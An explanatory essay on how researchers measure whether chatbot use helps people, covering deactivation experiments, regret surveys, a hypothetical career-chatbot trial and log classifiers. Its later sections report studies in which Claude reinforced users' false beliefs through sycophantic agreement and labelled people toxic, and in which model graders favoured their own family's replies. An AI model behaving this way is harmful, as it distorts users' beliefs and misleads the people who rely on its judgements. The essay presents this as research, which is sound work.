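In a normal deactivation experiment, participants give up a product while everyone else keeps it. Bursztyn and colleagues suspected that this makes social media look more valuable than it is. A student may want a lot of money to leave TikTok because all her friends are on it, but still prefer that none of them used it.

Researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students about three ways of giving up a platform for four weeks. Each student first said how much she would need to be paid to deactivate her own account while others kept theirs. The researchers then described a larger study that would go ahead if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at her university, and asked how much payment she would want to deactivate if the other participants were also being paid to do so. Finally, she could choose whether all participants, including her,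 would have their accounts deactivated. She could demand payment to accept this or give up money to make it happen.

| Average value to current users of four weeks of access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Others keep their accounts | $55 | $47 |
| Other participants have been asked to leave as well | $39 | $37 |
| The choice is between everyone having it and no participant having it | −$24 | −$6 |

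*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that TikTok is worth $55 to an average user by the usual measure, but that the same users would pay an average of $24 to get rid of it for themselves and the other participants. By the second measure, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. When the researchers included students who didn't use TikTok, the average amount students would pay to get rid of it rose to $43.

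We can see where the difference comes from by writing u for how well off a student is in each situation:

individual surplus = u(she has it, others have it) − u(she lacks it, others have it)

product market surplus = u(she has it, others have it) − u(she lacks it, nobody has it)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives how much worse it is, in dollars, to be without the product when others have it than when nobody does. For TikTok this is 55 − (−24), or $79 for four weeks, and for Instagram it is $53. Most of what a student is paid to give up TikTok therefore compensates her for being left out while others still use it. Bursztyn and colleagues call it a product market trap when people choose to use a product but would be better off if nobody had it.

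To test whether students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies, the researchers repeated the experiment with map and navigation apps, and students put a clearly positive value on the existence of those apps. Students who thought the larger Instagram study was more likely to go ahead valued the platform's existence even less, which suggests that disbelief in the study doesn't explain the results. On average, students thought there was about a 45 per cent chance that it would go ahead. The results come only from American students and two social platforms, and students can't know for certain how a campus without TikTok would feel.

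Some workers in the KAIST study described AI in similar terms. One said "everyone is using ChatGPT anyway", and another said that anyone who doesn't use it only loses out. This is evidence that people feel pressure to use AI, but not that they would prefer it didn't exist. Unlike TikTok, which would be dull if nobody else used it, a chatbot can correct a spreadsheet formula just as well if it has only one user.

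Whether AI is a trap probably depends on what people use it for. During her eleven weeks out of work, Ruth might use it to polish her job applications. If every other applicant does the same, nobody's chance of getting the job improves much, but Ruth would be at a disadvantage if she stopped. When she uses it to finish the monthly accounts early, she gains an hour even if every other accountant uses it too. Her employer and its customers may also gain, so even if all the accountants in a town would rather be without AI, the town might not be better off without it.

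Researchers could put the three questions to everyone in an office, then pay whole teams to give up AI together. This would also test the explanation for the fall in loneliness. When only Ruth gives up AI, she has more questions for her colleagues, but they don't bring any to her. If the whole team gave it up, they might talk more, or they might be too busy to help each other.

### Wanting payment to stop and being less lonely afterwards

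Suppose Ruth asks for $60 to give up AI for two weeks, gets it, and is slightly less lonely by the end because she has begun asking a colleague about the accounts instead of asking AI. Her price suggests that AI benefits her, while the change in her loneliness suggests that it harms her. Both can be correct, because her price covers everything she expects AI to do for her and loneliness is only one part of her life. She may know that she would talk to more people without AI and still prefer to keep it because it lets her leave work an hour earlier.

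She may also not have known that AI was making her lonelier. In that case, her $60 price for giving it up was honest but left out that effect. If she would pay $15 to be that much less lonely, AI is worth $45 to her overall. If she would pay $80, she would be $20 better off without it.

Economists can estimate the value of generative AI to consumers by adding up what people would accept to go without it. If 10 million people wanted an average of $20 a week, the estimate would be $10.4 billion a year. Subtracting the cost of loneliness from this total would count it twice for users who had already allowed for it when naming their price, but correctly for those who hadn't. The total would still leave out effects on other people, such as a colleague whom people no longer ask for help.

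The $40 a week in Zhao and colleagues' trial doesn't provide such an estimate. People could enter only if they were willing to give up AI for that amount, so it is only an upper limit on what each participant would have required. Some might have stopped for $5. Because the researchers excluded everyone who wanted more than $40, the figure gives no information about the people who value AI most.

Researchers could learn why Ruth's price and her loneliness disagree by asking for her price more than once:

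| Possible reason | What her answers would probably show |
|---|---|
| She values the time AI saves more than the extra company | She asks for about $60 again after the break, even when she knows the results of the trial |
| She didn't know that AI affected her loneliness | Her price falls after the break or when she learns the results, to her surprise |
| She has a habit of using AI | Her price falls after the break, as she predicted, and rises again once she has resumed using AI |
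| She wanted payment for the trouble of adjusting | She asks for less per week for a six-month break than for a two-week one |
| She was afraid of falling behind her colleagues | She asks for much less, or offers to pay, if they stop too |

More than one reason may apply to Ruth, and the answers would be easier to interpret as averages over many people than for her alone. Researchers should also ask a control group, at the same times, how much money they would accept to give up AI, since that amount may change with the season or when a better model comes out.

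If Ruth's price falls after the break, the later answer has an obvious advantage, because she has now lived both with and without AI. But she went without it for only two weeks, was paid $60 to do so, and knew she would get the chatbot back before the end of the quarter. A price she gives after six months without it would be better evidence of what AI is worth to her, because by then she would have built her own spreadsheet and her colleague might have grown tired of her questions.

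## Surveys that ask for a considered judgement afterwards

The most direct way to measure reflective endorsement is to let people use a chatbot as usual and ask them later whether a particular conversation was good for them. This is much easier than measuring what AI is worth to people by having them give it up for six months, which few would agree to do. But the answers depend on when researchers ask, what they show people first, what they ask them to compare the conversation with, and who replies.

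### How long to wait

Researchers who study regret about phone use have asked about it after different delays. Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Reflect, not Regret*, followed 29 Android users, mostly students in South Korea, for a week. Their software recognised which part of an app someone was using and, right after a session, prompted the person to report which parts they regretted. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, asked 17 people in the United States at 8 pm each day how far they agreed with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session." They waited until evening partly to avoid interrupting normal phone use. They also thought people needed time, since regret involves comparing what you did with what you could have done.

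How long to wait before a survey depends on what people are judging. They may regret watching videos within a few hours, but regretting a resignation may take longer. Someone who asked a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula can judge it the next day, whereas Ruth needed about six months. Longer waits have drawbacks, because people forget, stop replying, and have other experiences that affect their lives. Researchers can ask more than once, but they should fix the dates beforehand so that they can't stop when they like the answers.

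The delay before a survey also affects which regrets people report. Guo and colleagues cite work by Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, who found that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. A survey after one month may therefore favour a chatbot that discourages people from acting. If it had persuaded Ruth to stay in her old job, she might have had no regrets in April but serious ones ten years later.

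### Asking about moments and about yesterday

Two other methods rely less on memory. In experience sampling, researchers contact people at various times of day and ask what they are doing and how they feel. Scharbert and colleagues' four-week study of well-being, described earlier, worked this way. Guo and colleagues used the method to record intentions. When someone opened an app during a sampled session, the software showed the question "why are you here" with answers such as "get information" and "no specific goal". It never sampled two sessions within 10 minutes of each other, and after that the chance of sampling the next session rose steadily to 100 per cent at two hours. This spread the questions over the day, but people can still find such questions annoying or ignore them when busy.

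The day reconstruction method, which Kahneman and others introduced in 2004, avoids interrupting people during the day. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and report what they were doing in each, who they were with and how they felt. Researchers have validated the method mainly against experience sampling, which produces similar patterns of feeling over the day. This evidence is about averages, so one person may still misremember a particular conversation.

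Both methods measure feelings or intentions at a particular time rather than considered judgements, but they are useful for checking those judgements later. If Ruth had reported how she felt every evening during her eleven weeks out of work, a researcher could compare those reports with her September account of the period.

### Showing people the conversation and what followed

Guo and colleagues' software took a screenshot every five seconds, and participants looked through the screenshots before rating each session. Chatbot users can likewise reread a conversation before rating it, but a flattering reply may please them again. Some people also won't want researchers to store their conversations. One person declined to join Guo and colleagues' study because of privacy concerns.

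To find out how much rereading matters, a researcher could ask for a judgement from memory, show the conversation, and ask again. Some people might repeat their first answer to seem consistent. The researcher could avoid this by showing the conversation to a random half of the participants before they give any answer, but this needs more people.

Researchers must also decide whether to tell people things they don't know before asking for their judgement. Ruth knows what happened to her pay, but she may not know that the chatbot was unusually quick to praise her plan. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial of personalised AI, participants answered questions about regret before the researchers told them which version they had used. Asking again afterwards would have shown whether people felt differently once they knew how the AI had used their personal information.

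### What to compare the conversation with

Someone who says a conversation was good for her is comparing it with some alternative, and the researcher needs to know what that alternative is. Participants in Cho and colleagues' study considered what they could have gained by doing something else, such as getting work done, when they decided whether they regretted using a feature. Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner (2022) asked people directly which everyday activities they would have liked to do instead of the phone use they regretted.

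The alternative someone wishes she had chosen may differ from what she would have done without the chatbot. Ruth might say in September that she should have called her old friend, when she would have lain awake worrying. To estimate benefit, a researcher could ask, "If the chatbot had not been available, what would you most likely have done?" and then, "Compared with that, was the conversation good or bad for you?" It would be best to ask the first question in March, before Ruth knows how things turned out. Her answer is still a guess, so a survey also needs a randomised comparison group.

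### Whom to ask

Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot and 600 still use it a month later. Of those 600, 80 per cent say their first conversation did them good, compared with 30 per cent of the 400 who left. A survey inside the app at that point would show 80 per cent approval, but the figure for everyone who tried it is 60 per cent. Researchers should therefore choose their sample when people start and ask for permission to contact them later. They should also sample people instead of conversations, because otherwise someone who talks to the chatbot every night for a month would count about thirty times as much as someone who used it once.

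Many people will not reply to a later survey. *Regret and Therapeutic Decisions in Multiple Sclerosis Care* lists surveys of regret among health workers with response rates of about 17 to 31 per cent. In *Discomfort and intolerance during 24-hour multichannel intraluminal impedance-pH monitoring*, 33 of 55 patients (60 per cent) answered questions about an uncomfortable test for reflux, and 21 of them (64 per cent) agreed that having the test had been the right decision. Among all 55, the share could be anywhere from 38 per cent, if none of the other 22 would have agreed, to 78 per cent, if all of them would have.

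Reminders and payments can raise the response rate. Researchers can also take a random sample of the people who didn't reply and try much harder to reach them, for example by telephone. Some still won't answer, and they may include the people the advice harmed most. Statistical weighting can correct for differences in age or past use, but not for a bad experience the researchers don't know about.

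### Measuring regret with five statements

Medical researchers often measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, developed because they couldn't find a validated measure. People say how far they agree with five statements. The researcher gives each answer between 0 points, for the least regret, and 100, for the most, and averages them. In this invented example, Ruth answers about her resignation, using the wording in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*:

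| Statement | Ruth's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Agree | 25 |
| I regret the choice that was made | Disagree | 25 |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | Neither agree nor disagree | 50 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Strongly disagree | 0 |
| The decision was a wise one | Agree | 25 |

Ruth's score is 25. Researchers often describe scores from 1 to 25 as mild regret and higher scores as moderate to strong regret, so hers is at the top of the mild range.

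Brehaut and colleagues tested the scale on four groups of patients facing different medical decisions. Patients' answers to the five statements were consistent with one another. Those with more regret were less satisfied with their decision (correlations of −0.40 to −0.60), had felt more conflict about it (0.31 to 0.52), and rated their quality of life somewhat lower (−0.25 to −0.27). Because all of these are patients' own reports, they are evidence that the scale measures regret, but not that people with high scores decided badly.

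A researcher who adapts the scale for chatbots can't assume that this validation still applies. OHRI, the Canadian research institute that distributes the scale, states on its *Decision Regret Scale* page that users may change the wording only to name the condition or decision. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* found that some researchers had rewritten the scale for patients' relatives without validating the new version. In Ruth's case, "the decision" could mean resigning or asking a chatbot about resigning, and she may regret only one of them. The researcher should name the decision and validate any new statements about the conversation.

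Small differences in wording can change people's answers a lot. In *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?*, 136 patients averaged about 7 points on the statement about regretting their choice, but 15 on the one about making the same choice again. The difference was larger among the patients who had the reflux test. Of these, 64 per cent thought it had been the right decision, but only 27 per cent said they would have it again if necessary. People can be glad they had an unpleasant test and still not want another, just as Ruth might value the March conversation and never want to repeat it.

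The number of questions matters too. *Psychological distress does not predict decisional regret in patients undergoing spinal reconstruction* reports that 41 per cent of patients had no regret on the five-statement scale, compared with 63 per cent on a single question. Some of this gap is probably because patients had to give the most favourable answer five times to count as having no regret on the scale, but only once on the single question.

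Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting the answers to each statement and using the same wording for every group. But they still can't compare levels of regret across different surveys. In *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, almost 50 per cent of respondents scored above 25, compared with about 15 per cent of the vocal fold patients. The people with chronic pain answered about the most difficult decision they had faced, so the difference doesn't show that they had made worse choices.

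### What people say they want from social media

Social media companies rank posts mainly by what they predict users will click on, reply to or keep watching. Some have also asked users to judge posts. Facebook, for example, has asked people whether a post was worth their time. A company could check such answers by asking the same people again after a week and comparing the two sets. It would learn more this way than by comparing the answers with how often people return, which would make little sense if it introduced the question because returning is a poor measure of value.

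Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two kinds of evidence on Twitter. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. They mixed the tweets together and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

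Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. Users also thought the algorithm's tweets expressed more anger and hostility towards the other political side, and felt worse about that side after reading them.

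Milli and colleagues then simulated a third timeline from the ten tweets that each user said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's selection, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So people's stated preferences may show what they value better than their clicks do, but still reinforce their political biases. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per user to draw on, so the researchers couldn't test whether users would have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents.

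These answers are also closer to momentary satisfaction than to reflective endorsement, because users gave them straight after reading each tweet. Guo and colleagues' participants had more time to think. They regretted social media more than other phone use, and regretted sessions most when they picked up the phone without a purpose. Within social media apps, they most regretted looking at comments and algorithmically recommended content. People who opened an app to contact someone ended up doing something else more than 60 per cent of the time, and regretted the session slightly more when they did.

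These activities weren't randomly assigned, so boredom or a bad mood may have caused both the browsing and the regret. Even so, it would be useful to ask chatbot users what they want before they begin. Someone who opens a chatbot to correct a formula and is still discussing her childhood an hour later may enjoy the conversation but regret it that evening.

### What researchers have asked chatbot users

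Akbulut and colleagues' trial, published in September 2026, asked only about regret over sharing personal information with the AI. On the last day, participants rated three statements that closely resemble the first three on the Decision Regret Scale. People who had used the version with a survey profile scored 0.14 points higher for regret, on a seven-point scale, than people whose AI had no information about them. For the version with a memory, the difference was 0.08 points. Both differences could be due to chance, and the first is compatible with anything from a very small decrease to an increase of about 0.3 points.

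The researchers asked every day whether people would act on the AI's advice, but they didn't follow up weeks later to ask whether people had acted on it and were glad. They also analysed only those who completed all five sessions. Participants could ask the researchers to delete their data, and the one person who did had dropped out before the end, so the regret scores would not have included their view anyway. One case is weak evidence, but deletion requests are a useful check on what people say about regret.

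In *Detecting Experiential Differences Between LLM Versions Using Psychometric Scales* (2025), van der Maden, Okopnyi and colleagues asked 39 people to write a journal entry with one of two versions of Claude. Sessions lasted about nine minutes, and participants completed established questionnaires on reflection, emotional awareness, motivation and psychological needs straight afterwards. The newer version scored slightly higher on all of them, but every difference could have been due to chance. The researchers had planned follow-up interviews but couldn't contact anyone because of the study's anonymity requirements.

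Luettgau and colleagues asked people two to three weeks later whether an AI's advice had made them feel better, but those who had followed advice about a hobby approved of it just as much.

### Good advice that turns out badly

People tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the result depended on luck. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In experiments by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey in the 1980s, participants rated a doctor's decision to operate as better if the patient survived, although the doctor had known the same facts in either case.

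Suppose a chatbot advises 100 people to ask for a pay rise. Seventy get one, and the other 30 are embarrassed and regret asking. The advice may have been sound for all 100, but 30 per cent would say in a survey that they regretted following it. A chatbot that always advised people not to ask would cause very little regret within a month, but most of them would miss out on a pay rise.

*Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* distinguishes regret at having made a bad decision from regret at learning that another choice would have turned out better. Researchers can ask about these separately, for example with the question "Judging only by what you knew at the time, was the advice sound?" But people can't easily ignore what they have since learned. Independent advisers can read the conversation and judge the advice without knowing the outcome, though they know less about what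 matters to the user.

Random assignment also helps, because each group should have about the same share of good and bad luck. But it doesn't remove outcome bias if one chatbot encourages people to take more risks, because more of its users will have results to regret, whether or not the risks were sensible.

### Defending a choice

Outcome bias can make people regret sound decisions, but the wish to justify a choice can reduce regret. Ruth can't get her old job back, so it would be painful to conclude that she should have kept it. She may instead remember the job as worse than it was. In the vocal fold study, 61 per cent of patients reported no regret. Most of them may have been entirely satisfied, but patients who had persuaded themselves that they chose well would have the same score.

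A researcher could ask Ruth what she would advise a friend with the same manager and the same savings. She may find it easier to admit that a friend should wait for the bonus. But she may also recommend resigning because any other answer would imply that she was wrong. Asking her before she resigns would avoid this, though she wouldn't yet know the consequences.

She may also misremember the conversation, especially if its best moment or its ending has affected her memory of the rest. Rereading it may not remind her what she hoped for at the time, so the researcher could ask her in March to write down what she expects to happen by September. If she predicted a new job within three weeks and found one after eleven, she couldn't easily claim that she had expected the delay. But making the prediction might make her think more carefully and change her decision, so the researcher should ask every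 group to make one.

### A survey for a career chatbot

Suppose a company wants to know whether its career chatbot helps people. Over a month, it invites a random sample of new and regular users just as they begin to ask about a decision at work. It recruits 3,000 who agree to be contacted later, and counts all of them in the study, even those who leave the chat after one message.

The company randomly assigns 1,000 people to its current chatbot and 1,000 to a more cautious version, which asks about savings, timing and alternatives before it gives advice. The other 1,000 answer written questions about their decision and get access to the chatbot after four weeks. Some of them will use another chatbot in the meantime, so the company has to ask whether they did. If 60 per cent of each group answer the last survey, the study can reliably detect differences of about 0.16 standard deviations between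 any two groups.

| When | What the company asks |
|---|---|
| Before the session | What do you hope to get from this? If it weren't available, what would you most likely do? |
| As the session ends | How much did you like it, from 1 to 7? What do you expect to have happened in four weeks? |
| After one week | Have you acted on your decision? Compared with what you would most likely have done otherwise, was the session good or bad for you, from −3 to 3? |
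| After four weeks | The same questions again, before and after rereading the session. Judging only by what you knew then, was any advice sound? What has happened to your job, pay and sleep? Whom have you asked about the decision since, including any chatbot? |

Suppose the average answers, before anyone rereads the session, are as follows:

| | Current chatbot | Cautious chatbot | Written questions |
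|---|---|---|---|
| Liking as the session ends (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Good or bad for you, after one week (−3 to 3) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Good or bad for you, after four weeks (−3 to 3) | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Acted on the decision within four weeks | 48% | 31% | 30% |

People like the current chatbot best, and after a week they still think it did them the most good. After four weeks, they rate it no higher than the written questions, and they rate the cautious version 0.4 points higher.

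The company should first check whether missing answers could explain that lead. With a 60 per cent response rate in each chatbot group, the lead would disappear only if the people who didn't reply rated the current version 0.6 points higher, on average, than the cautious one. The company can test this by telephoning a random sample of the people who didn't reply.

Next, the company could look separately at people who acted on their decision. Suppose that among users of the current version, those who acted rate it −0.1 and those who didn't rate it 1.4. For the cautious version, the ratings are 0.8 and 1.2. The current version may have encouraged people to act too soon. Or, like Ruth four weeks after she resigned, the people who acted may be in the worst part of a change that will turn out well. The company can't settle this by comparing only the people who acted, because the current version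 seems to have persuaded about 17 more people in every hundred to act, and those extra people may have been in a weaker position to begin with.

Independent careers advisers could grade conversations from both versions without knowing what followed. If they also prefer the cautious version, and its users are no worse off in work, pay or sleep, the company has a good reason to adopt it despite its lower end-of-session ratings. If the advisers see no difference, the company should repeat the survey after six months before it changes anything, because by then some people who resigned will have found better jobs and some who stayed may wish they had left.

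The company should also compare the ratings with what each person wanted beforehand. If someone only wanted to complain about her manager for ten minutes, and did nothing differently afterwards, her rating at the end of the session may be her most useful answer in the survey.

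## Estimating benefit from conversation logs

A survey like this one needs thousands of people who agree to be contacted and then reply. AI companies already store far more conversations, including those of people who would ignore any survey. If researchers could tell from the stored text which conversations had helped, they could estimate benefit for almost every user without asking anyone. But they can see only what the user and the AI wrote, and have to infer whether the conversation helped.

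### How researchers study a million conversations

Nobody can read a million conversations, and most users wouldn't want anyone to read theirs. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic deals with both problems. Clio is a system in which language models read the conversations and human analysts see only summaries of large groups. It works in stages:

1. **Describing each conversation.** A language model answers a question such as "What is the topic?" and leaves out private details. Clio counts simpler things, such as the number of turns, directly.
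2. **Grouping.** Clio converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and puts neighbouring ones into the same group.
3. **Summarising.** A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
4. **Removing private information.** Clio discards groups that contain too few people or conversations. Another model then reads the remaining summaries and removes any that could identify someone.
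5. **Sorting.** Clio arranges the groups under broader headings so that analysts can browse them.

A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries of 5,000 conversations, but this result is not a mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from such summaries.

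To check Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Harm is harder to recognise than topic. The researchers also compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate model's ratings of concern. The classifiers often flagged innocent requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details, so Ruth's request for criticism of her CV could have been counted as harmful. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

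Researchers count conversations of a certain kind with a log classifier, a program that labels stored conversations and is now usually a language model with written instructions. Because a good model is expensive to run, they may first use a cheaper one to screen out irrelevant conversations. They then compare the model's labels with those of a person who reads a sample without seeing the model's answers.

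This check can reveal large errors. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, checked 194 conversations by hand. The classifier that separated work, coursework and personal use matched the human labels 88 per cent of the time. Another classifier was meant to identify conversations in which people were expressing themselves rather than asking for information or getting something done. It found 78 per cent of the conversations that the human reader put in this category (its recall), but only 35 per cent of those it labelled this way were correct (its precision). At these rates, it would count about 2.2 times as many such conversations as the human reader did.

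### Was the user satisfied?

Users' next messages often reveal whether they liked a reply. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) measured how much these messages help a classifier identify satisfaction. Given only the conversation up to the chatbot's reply, the classifier was about 75 per cent accurate, averaged over satisfied and dissatisfied users. Adding the user's next message raised this to about 95 per cent. The improvement was much smaller on conversations from a public chatbot, whose users didn't have to explain what was wrong with a bad reply. No user message follows the final reply in a conversation, so the classifier has the least evidence at the point where the user either got what she wanted or gave up.

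*WildFeedback* (2024) lists signs of satisfaction for a language model to look for, including thanks, praise and a friendly goodbye, but also following the AI's suggestions and sharing more personal details. By these signs, Ruth was very satisfied in March, and Daniel was satisfied almost every evening until September. These labels would be correct, because both of them liked the conversations, but it would be wrong to report them as evidence of benefit.

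Signs of dissatisfaction can also mislead. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) treats words such as "no" and "don't" as frequent signs that a programmer disliked the previous reply, and combines them with a language model's 1-to-5 score for that reply. But someone who writes "don't change anything else" may be very pleased with the code she has.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, applied classifiers to ChatGPT's logs. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), their satisfaction classifier rated more than four interactions good for every one it rated bad by mid-2025. The ratio was highest for self-expression, at seven to one, and lowest for multimedia and technical help. National Review quotes the paper's finding that requests for information or advice scored higher than requests to produce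 something, both on the classifier and in users' direct feedback. This agreement is a good sign that the classifier measures satisfaction.

The difference between topics is harder to interpret. ChatGPT may be better at listening than at fixing printers, but the difference could also come from how soon users discover that the help was bad. Someone whose printer still doesn't work will find out within minutes and complain in the same conversation, while someone who gets bad advice about her marriage may not find out for months. The classifier would therefore probably find more satisfied users in conversations about marriage even if the two kinds of help were equally good.

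*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can predict satisfaction, using conversations from a popular Chinese assistant whose users had agreed to share them. In 40,000 sampled sessions, users clicked "dislike" only 65 times, but the researchers found 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. Counting only clicks would miss most of this frustration.

In the main test, 26 models had to identify which of 2,000 replies had received positive feedback and which had received negative feedback. There were 1,000 of each, and all 26 models labelled too many replies as positive. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1 per cent of the positive replies but only 61.5 per cent of the negative ones. DeepSeek V3 recognised 99.7 per cent of the positive replies and 11.6 per cent of the negative ones. A company that used DeepSeek V3 to estimate satisfaction with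 these replies would conclude that users liked 94 per cent of them, when they liked only half. With Claude Opus 4.7, the estimate would be about 64 per cent.

Hong and colleagues suggest that models detect factual mistakes more easily than excessive length or emotional insensitivity. They improved the results by training a model on about 17,000 replies with real feedback. It correctly identified 82.1 per cent of the good replies and 72.4 per cent of the bad ones. This training helps the model predict likes and dislikes, but if people like flattery, the model will probably learn to predict likes for flattering replies too.

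When asked to compare replies in the study, GPT‑5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred those from their own model families 75 to 84 per cent of the time, but Claude Opus 4.7 underrated its own family's replies. A company that uses its model to grade its own conversations therefore can't assume that the grades are fair, or know in advance whether they will be too high or too low.

### Did the task succeed?

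A log sometimes contains direct evidence that a task failed, such as an error message the user pastes into the chat. More often, researchers have to work out whether the answer was right, and the user's satisfaction is weak evidence that it was.

Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, asked programmers to use GitHub's Copilot assistant to check whether a medical-records program met requirements drawn from American health privacy law. The programmers rated the assistant's assessments about 3.3 out of 4 on average. Compared with answers two experts had already worked out, its verdicts scored 0.38 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, and it scored only 0.20 for finding the relevant code. In one case it confused resetting a password with creating one, and the participant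 strongly agreed with its assessment.

The researchers then tested which of 21 features of the conversations predicted satisfaction. People were less satisfied when the assistant's replies were longer and when it supplied information in more of its turns, and more satisfied when it took the initiative. Task success did not predict satisfaction clearly enough to stay in the final model. But the analysis covered only 32 conversations, enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.48 or more, so success could still matter a good deal. The evidence that these programmers approved of many wrong answers is stronger than the evidence that correctness did not affect their satisfaction.

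Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn developers not to train an assistant to maximise the features that predicted satisfaction. They expect this would make the assistant's wrong answers more convincing without making it more accurate.

### Did the conversation do harm?

A correct answer can still leave someone worse off. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for a form of harm they call situational disempowerment. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values.

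Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the land is scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs above the environment. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but be too busy to write her own public comment, so she submits one from the AI that misstates her position. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS is just as able to see the world accurately and act on her values.

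Researchers can't usually tell from a conversation what someone's authentic values are, which is difficult even for the person herself. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to the potential in a doctor's power over a patient, which can exist without the doctor ever misusing it. The classifier rated each conversation as having no potential or mild, moderate or severe potential of three kinds:

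| Kind of potential | Example of a mild case | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Distorting beliefs | The AI doesn't correct a mistaken statistic | The AI confirms that there is a government plot against the user |
| Distorting value judgements | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on a moral question | The user says she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Distorting actions | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life |

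A cheaper model screened out most of the conversations and passed 110,233 to Claude Opus 4.5 for rating. The classifier detected severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076 per cent of all conversations, or about 1,140. Severe potential of the two other kinds was rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

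Claude most often reinforced false beliefs by enthusiastically agreeing with something the user already suspected, and rarely invented them. In most groups of such conversations, the claims became more extreme as the conversation continued. Some users asked "am I crazy?" and treated each confirmation as further proof. In cases involving value judgements, users typically wanted a verdict on someone they knew, and Claude called the person toxic or narcissistic. In cases involving actions, Claude often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users seemed to send unchanged.

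Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. They counted statements such as "I should have listened to my own intuition" and actions people had taken because of false beliefs. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but no confirmed distortion of value judgements. Most of the people with distorted beliefs expressed no regret, so a search for regret alone would have missed them.

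### What flagged conversations tell us about ratings

The study then examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues say the pattern was consistent across areas of life, so higher ratings for conversations about relationships than for those about software don't fully explain it.

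These users may have been right. If Ruth's manager really was taking credit for her work, she benefited from hearing it, even if a classifier flagged how firmly the AI agreed with her. A thumbs-up also applies to the whole conversation, which may have contained a useful explanation as well as a reckless verdict. And nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The result shows that developers can't rely on the ratings to identify these conversations, but it doesn't establish that people prefer to be disempowered.

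Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that were likely to produce disempowering replies and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They then picked the replies that scored highest on a reward model trained to score helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. So the reward model didn't seem to score such replies higher, as users did in the raw thumbs data, but it didn't penalize them either. The program that judged which replies were disempowering was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect.

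Flagged conversations also became more common in the feedback data over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the researchers don't attribute the whole increase to them. Users may have become more willing to confide in an AI. Or they may have sent less feedback about simple mistakes as models made fewer of them, making personal conversations a larger share of the total.

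### How many of the flags are right?

When a problem is rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose that 0.076 per cent of conversations really are severe. Suppose also that the classifier flags 90 per cent of the severe ones (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99.9 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity). These error rates are assumptions for the sake of the example, and Sharma and colleagues didn't report them. Out of a million conversations:

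| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 684 | 999 | 1,683 |
| Not flagged | 76 | 998,241 | 998,317 |
| Total | 760 | 999,240 | 1,000,000 |

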